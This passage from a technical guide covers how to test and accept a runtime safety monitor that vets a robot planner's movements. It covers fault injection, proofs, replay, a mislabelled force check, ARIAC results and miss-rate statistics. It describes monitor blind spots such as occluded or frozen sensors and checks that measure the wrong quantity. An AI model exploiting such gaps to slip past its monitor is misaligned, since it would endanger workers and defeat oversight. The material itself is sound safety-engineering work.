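The scanner needs the most attention. If its window is dirty, both the planner and the monitor may fail to detect a worker, so the planner may propose a movement towards the worker and the monitor may allow it. The designers could add a pressure mat that only the monitor reads. If the dirty scanner caused nine-tenths of the shared faults, and the mat made the monitor as good at stopping those proposals as it is with the others, the proportion of shared faults would fall from 10% to 1%. Unsafe actions that the monitor misses would fall from one in 9,200 actions to one in 50,000.

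## Testing the monitor and judging whether it is good enough

Separate sensors and a separate controller make it less likely that the monitor misses a dangerous action, but the designers still have to find out how often it does. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, recommends increasing the realism and the physical danger of tests gradually, and adding new simulated tests whenever a physical one fails. At the bench, the designers could work in six steps:

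| Step | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Review the rules with people who know the work | Missing, unclear or impractical rules | Whether the software applies the rules correctly |
| Verify the decision logic | The right response to every possible input | Whether the inputs are true and the limits suitable |
| Replay recorded traces | Verdicts on real, noisy sensor data | What would have happened after an intervention |
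| Inject faults | The response to failures that are rare in normal use | The response to failures nobody thought of |
| Test the whole robot | Real reaction times and stopping distances | Behaviour outside the test plan |
| Observe a limited deployment | Problems with real workers and routines | How often the monitor misses rare dangers |

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, explain that the properties in a conventional safety monitor come from an analysis of the whole system, and that domain experts formalise them. At the bench, those experts include the worker, the supervisor and the maintenance technician. The designers could describe 20 short scenes and ask each person for a verdict before revealing the monitor's. In one scene, the worker might lean across the line to pick up a bolt while the arm pauses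 between two movements. If the three people disagree, the rule is unclear. If they agree with each other but not with the monitor, the formal rule is probably wrong.

### Proving the decision logic

LeanSafeHRC, the monitor by Rashid, is a good example of what a proof can establish. It has four settings: a warning distance, a stopping distance, a maximum speed and a maximum contact force. Its inputs are the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force, the robot's operating mode, whether a person is present and whether there is an emergency signal. From these it calculates one of four risk levels, each with its own response. Rashid ran it on seven test states:

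| Test state | Risk level | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No person present | Safe | Continue |
| Person at a safe distance | Safe | Continue |
| Person within the warning distance | Warning | Reduce speed |
| Person at a safe distance, robot too fast | Warning | Reduce speed |
| Person within the stopping distance | Danger | Protective stop |
| Person at a safe distance, contact force too high | Danger | Protective stop |
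| Person at a safe distance, emergency signal | Emergency | Emergency stop |

Seven examples can't rule out a mistake in an eighth. Rashid therefore proved three main theorems that cover every combination of settings and inputs:

- The monitor always selects a response that its policy allows at the current risk level.
- It lets the robot continue unrestricted only if the risk level is "safe".
- No response that the policy allows is milder than the one it selects.

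The proofs apply to the same definitions that run as the monitor, which avoids the gap that Safe-ROS has between its verified model and the robot's code.

The theorems hold for all settings, including unsafe ones. If an installer enters a stopping distance of 2 centimetres instead of 2 metres, all three theorems still hold, but the arm may hit the worker. To choose suitable limits, the designers need the separation-distance formula and measurements of how quickly this robot stops.

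The theorems hold even when the inputs are false. If a trolley hides the worker from the scanner, the monitor receives the input "no person present", and the proven response is to continue. The inputs also don't include the age of a reading, so the monitor cannot tell a frozen scanner from a worker standing still. Rashid has not yet connected the monitor to a robot or to live sensors.

### Replaying recordings and injecting faults

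Recordings from the bench contain the reflections, gaps and late messages that a proof leaves out. The designers can replay them through the monitor, compare its verdicts with those of people who have watched the video, and repeat the test after every software change. But the recorded events don't change in response to the monitor. If it orders a stop partway through, the arm in the recording keeps moving, and the rest of the recording shows a situation that the stop might have prevented. Replay can therefore reveal wrong verdicts, but not whether a fallback action would have worked.

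Recordings also contain few serious failures, so testers have to cause some on purpose. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) describes a way to do this in ROS 2. A node between a sensor and the rest of the software corrupts, delays or drops messages, and a script shuts down whole programs. *Sandbox-Enabled Digital Twin for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) proposes a similar setup that would leave the robot's own software unchanged and let testers compare two versions of a program under the same replayed conditions.

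Faults that produce no error message deserve the most attention. *BT-Agent* (2026) injects unreported jumps in a robot's estimated position, and actions that report success although the robot has not finished them. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) includes failures that develop gradually, such as a joint sensor that drifts. The designers of the bench could try these:

| Injected fault | What the monitor should do |
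|---|---|
| The scanner keeps repeating its last reading | Treat the area as occupied |
| The robot's estimated position jumps by half a metre | Slow the robot until a second position estimate agrees |
| The gripper reports "closed" while it is open | Check the gripper's position sensor and refuse the drive |
| The scanner's distances grow by a centimetre a minute | Detect that a fixed post appears to have moved |

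Testers must also confirm that each fault took effect, since delaying a command to the arm tests nothing if no command was due. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) checked this in simulated tests of robot arms, then judged safety and task success separately. In 82 valid runs, the robot completed its task despite a safety violation. In one example, it let go of an object before the receiver was ready, which at the bench would mean dropping the wrench. Valid evidence came from 63 of the 74 possible combinations of task, control software and fault. Testers should count the other 11 as untested, not as passed.

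### A check that measures the wrong thing

A check can also respond in tests while measuring the wrong quantity. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, found such a check when they audited their own monitor for simulated robot arms. The check was called a force limit, but it did not measure contact force. It multiplied the size of the commanded movement by 15 and compared the result with a threshold of 20 newtons. This made it a second speed limit, which capped the movement at 1.33 when another check already capped it at 1.5. An arm pressing slowly on a worker's hand would pass the check regardless of how much force it applied.

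If a check meant to limit force actually measures speed, a test with fast movements would still trigger it and make it look as if it worked. To expose the mistake, testers need cases in which force and speed are not both high. They could press the arm slowly against a force gauge until the force exceeds the limit, then move it quickly through empty air. A correct force check would trigger only in the first case.

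The overall score was misleading too. When Qin and colleagues injected unsafe actions, the monitor removed 98% to 100% of violations in five of six tasks, but only by discarding about 98% to 100% of all the robot's actions. It discarded so many because somebody had placed a forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace. These discarded actions are clearer evidence that the monitor kept the robot from working than the task results are. The robot completed no tasks with the monitor on, but with it off the robot also failed five of the six tasks and succeeded in only 2% of runs in the sixth.

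In the sixth task, which used two arms, violations fell only from 6,099 to 3,973. The monitor received the position of just one arm, so it could not detect when the other left the permitted area.

The original evaluation program also never passed the arm's position to the monitor, which used zero instead. Zero happened to lie in the forbidden zone, so the monitor blocked everything. Qin and colleagues point out that two simple tests would have caught the misplaced zone and the missing position. One checks that the monitor allows a movement known to be safe, and the other checks that the position it receives matches the one in the simulator.

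Monitors for camera software can have a similar problem if they flag images that differ from the training data. As Dario and colleagues note, an unusual image is only a rough sign of an error, because a model may interpret it correctly and misread a familiar one. Testers should therefore count the dangerous errors such a monitor catches, not the unusual images it flags.

### Testing the whole robot

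Only a physical test can show how far the robot travels before it stops. ARRNet's *Safety Stopping and Collision Avoidance Test Procedure v1.2* (2025), written for agricultural robots, lists what to record in each trial, including the obstacle's type and movement, the time and distance at which the robot detects it, the reaction time, whether the robot stops or turns away, and the final clearance. Testers also note missed and false detections and match the video with the sensor logs. A template for such tests from the European standards bodies, CEN-CENELEC (2022), includes an example in which a mobile platform must keep its separation distance.

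In bench tests, the testers should use a padded dummy on a rail instead of a worker. They can pull it towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second from several directions, including from behind a trolley, while the robot carries its heaviest part. They should then use the longest stopping distance they measure in the separation-distance formula.

### The ARIAC contest and the price of stopping

The tests should also measure how much work the robot gets done, to show any trade-off with safety. Ferrando and colleagues tested the 2020 monitor described earlier in ARIAC, a simulated factory contest. Their study could not measure a trade-off between safety and contest score because the monitor only logged errors and did not affect the score. They also took the speeds and the distance directly from the simulator, 100 times a second, so they tested the distance rule with perfect measurements.

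The 2023 contest made it possible to measure the cost in time. Whenever the robot came too close to the simulated person, the team received a penalty, the robot shut down for 15 seconds, and the simulator moved the person to a safe place. Becker, Downs and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of the Human Presence among Robots in the ARIAC 2023*, later reran one team's software with three kinds of simulated person. A "helpful" person turned round on seeing the robot, an "indifferent" one ignored it, and an "antagonistic" one walked towards it. The table gives the time to complete one assembly task, with the number of breaches in brackets:

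| Assembly station | Nobody present | Helpful | Indifferent | Antagonistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8 s | 42.1 s (0) | 56.1 s (1) | 57.6 s (1) |
| 2 | 45.3 s | 45.2 s (0) | 77.4 s (2) | 92.7 s (3) |
| 3 | 40.9 s | 85.2 s (3) | 70.9 s (2) | 86.8 s (3) |
| 4 | 47.4 s | Not completed | Not completed | Not completed |

The shutdowns account for almost all the lost time. With the antagonistic person at station 2, three shutdowns took up 45 of the 47 extra seconds. Becker and colleagues suggest letting the robot stop itself briefly, without a penalty, when a person comes near. At station 4, the robot never finished. The person always walked there first, and the safe place was close by, so the person kept returning and shutting the robot down.

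Each of these times comes from a single run, and the team's software did nothing to avoid the person, so a planner that did would probably lose less time. The results also show that it is hard to design an easy or a difficult test person. At station 3, the helpful person caused as many breaches as the antagonistic one because both directions of travel led past the robot. Tests at the bench should therefore vary the worker's route and starting point as well as their attitude to the robot.

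### Five measures

The designers can judge the monitor by five measures:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Missed-violation rate | Unsafe proposals that the monitor allows, divided by all unsafe proposals |
| False-stop rate | Interventions per hour when no violation was imminent |
| Response time | Time from the start of the danger to the end of the response, such as the arm coming to rest |
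| Task completion | Share of tasks the robot completes with the monitor, compared with the same tasks without it |
| Accuracy of human-violation records | Share of records that are correct, and share of real violations that have a record |

Testers should separately count dangers that arise without a new proposal, as when a worker walks up to a moving arm. They should report the slowest response time as well as the average, and measure response times under full message traffic, because ROSMonitoring slowed down sharply when it had too many messages to handle.

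To check the violation records, somebody who has not read them should watch the video and write down what happened. The testers then score each field of the records against that account separately, because a record can have the right time but the wrong person. They should do this on ordinary shifts, so that violations are as rare as in normal use.

The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes running the same scenarios with and without a monitor to separate its benefits from its drawbacks. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines three quantities for this comparison: *safety gain* is the hazard the monitor removes, *residual hazard* is the hazard that remains, and *availability cost* is the useful work lost.

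Suppose the bench robot attempts 1,000 simulated deliveries. Without the monitor, 40 runs include a violation and the robot completes 950 deliveries. With the monitor, 4 runs include a violation and the robot completes 900 deliveries. The safety gain is 36 runs, the residual hazard is 4 runs and the availability cost is 50 deliveries. A monitor that never let the robot move would have the maximum safety gain of 40 runs, but its availability cost would be all 950 deliveries.

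### What 300 tests without a miss can show

Suppose the monitor blocks all of 300 unsafe test proposals. Its true miss rate may still be above zero. If the monitor misses a proportion *p* of unsafe proposals and the tests are independent, the probability of no miss in *n* tests is:

`(1 − p)ⁿ`

A monitor with a miss rate of 1% has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of passing 300 independent tests without a miss. A higher miss rate would make that result even less likely, so 300 tests without a miss support an upper bound of about 1% at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a simple version of this calculation to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication: after *n* cases without one, where *n* is more than 30, the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*. Showing that a monitor's miss rate is below 0.1%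 would therefore take about 3,000 tests without a miss.

A 1% miss rate may be too high. In the earlier example, it led to an unsafe action about once every 50 days. A monitor could still have that miss rate after a perfect score in 300 tests.

If the monitor misses one of the 300, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. The designers can fix the fault, but they then need new test cases because they have adapted the monitor to the old ones.

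The calculation also requires tests that are independent and resemble the unsafe proposals the planner makes. Replaying one scene 300 times at slightly different speeds is closer to one test than to 300. In their audit, Qin and colleagues deployed 12 deliberately damaged robot skills to test a program that should detect the drop in performance. It caught nine. The skills came from four training runs, and all three misses came from the same run, so they treat the 12 cases as four observations.

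An overall result can also hide a weakness. If 30 of the 300 proposals involve a dirty scanner window, even a perfect score only supports an upper bound of about 10% on the error rate for that fault. The designers should decide which faults matter most and set a number of tests for each.

A limited deployment adds little to these figures. If the planner made two unsafe proposals a day, as in the earlier example, it would make about 40 in a month of 20 working days. A month without a miss would therefore only support an upper bound of 7.5% on the miss rate. Somebody would also have to review the proposals the monitor allowed, because a miss triggers no alarm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that there may be no recorded harm because of limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reports or chance. The deployment is more useful for finding practical problems, such as workers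 parking a trolley in front of the scanner because they are tired of false stops.

### An acceptance checklist

The designers should set the pass marks before testing starts, so that they are not tempted to lower them after a disappointing result. Besides the five measures, the monitor has to pass tests of how it handles its own failure, old data, updates and recovery.

A frozen scanner may keep sending an old reading. If the time stamps are also old, the monitor only has to check them. If the scanner attaches new time stamps, the monitor can compare successive readings instead. Real readings vary slightly even when the worker stands still, so a series of identical ones suggests a fault.

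Changes to the rules, the planner, the sensors or the robot's tools can invalidate earlier results. Retesting after each change takes time and may delay good updates. Qin and colleagues tried an automatic check that compared each updated set of robot skills with the version in use. It rejected all 12 versions they had deliberately damaged, but the amount of damage made this almost certain. It also rejected 22.5% of the versions they had not damaged.

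The survey recommends that a stopped robot resume only when the cause has gone and an authorized person or system has renewed its permission. It also recommends limiting automatic recovery attempts. At the bench, a limit would prevent endless shutdowns like those at station 4 of the contest, because the robot would call the supervisor instead of trying again.

| Condition | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
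| Correct set-up | Run a delivery known to be safe, and compare the monitor's inputs with independent measurements | The monitor allows the delivery, and the inputs agree within the stated error |
| Loss of the monitor | Stop its program, cut its power and disconnect its network, each while the arm is moving | The arm is at rest within 0.5 seconds of the last valid message and stays there when the monitor returns |
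| Stale sensor data | Repeat the scanner's last reading, once with old time stamps and once with new ones | The monitor treats the area as occupied both times |
| Rule update | Install a new version, replay all recordings, then return to the old version | A person has approved every changed verdict, violation records show the correct version, and the robot does not move during either change |
| Recovery after a stop | Stop the robot while it drives, unfolds its arm and hands over a wrench | It carries out the right fallback action, discards old approvals and waits for a new request and a new check |
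| Repeated stops | Have the dummy return to the same place after every restart | After three stops, the robot waits for the supervisor |
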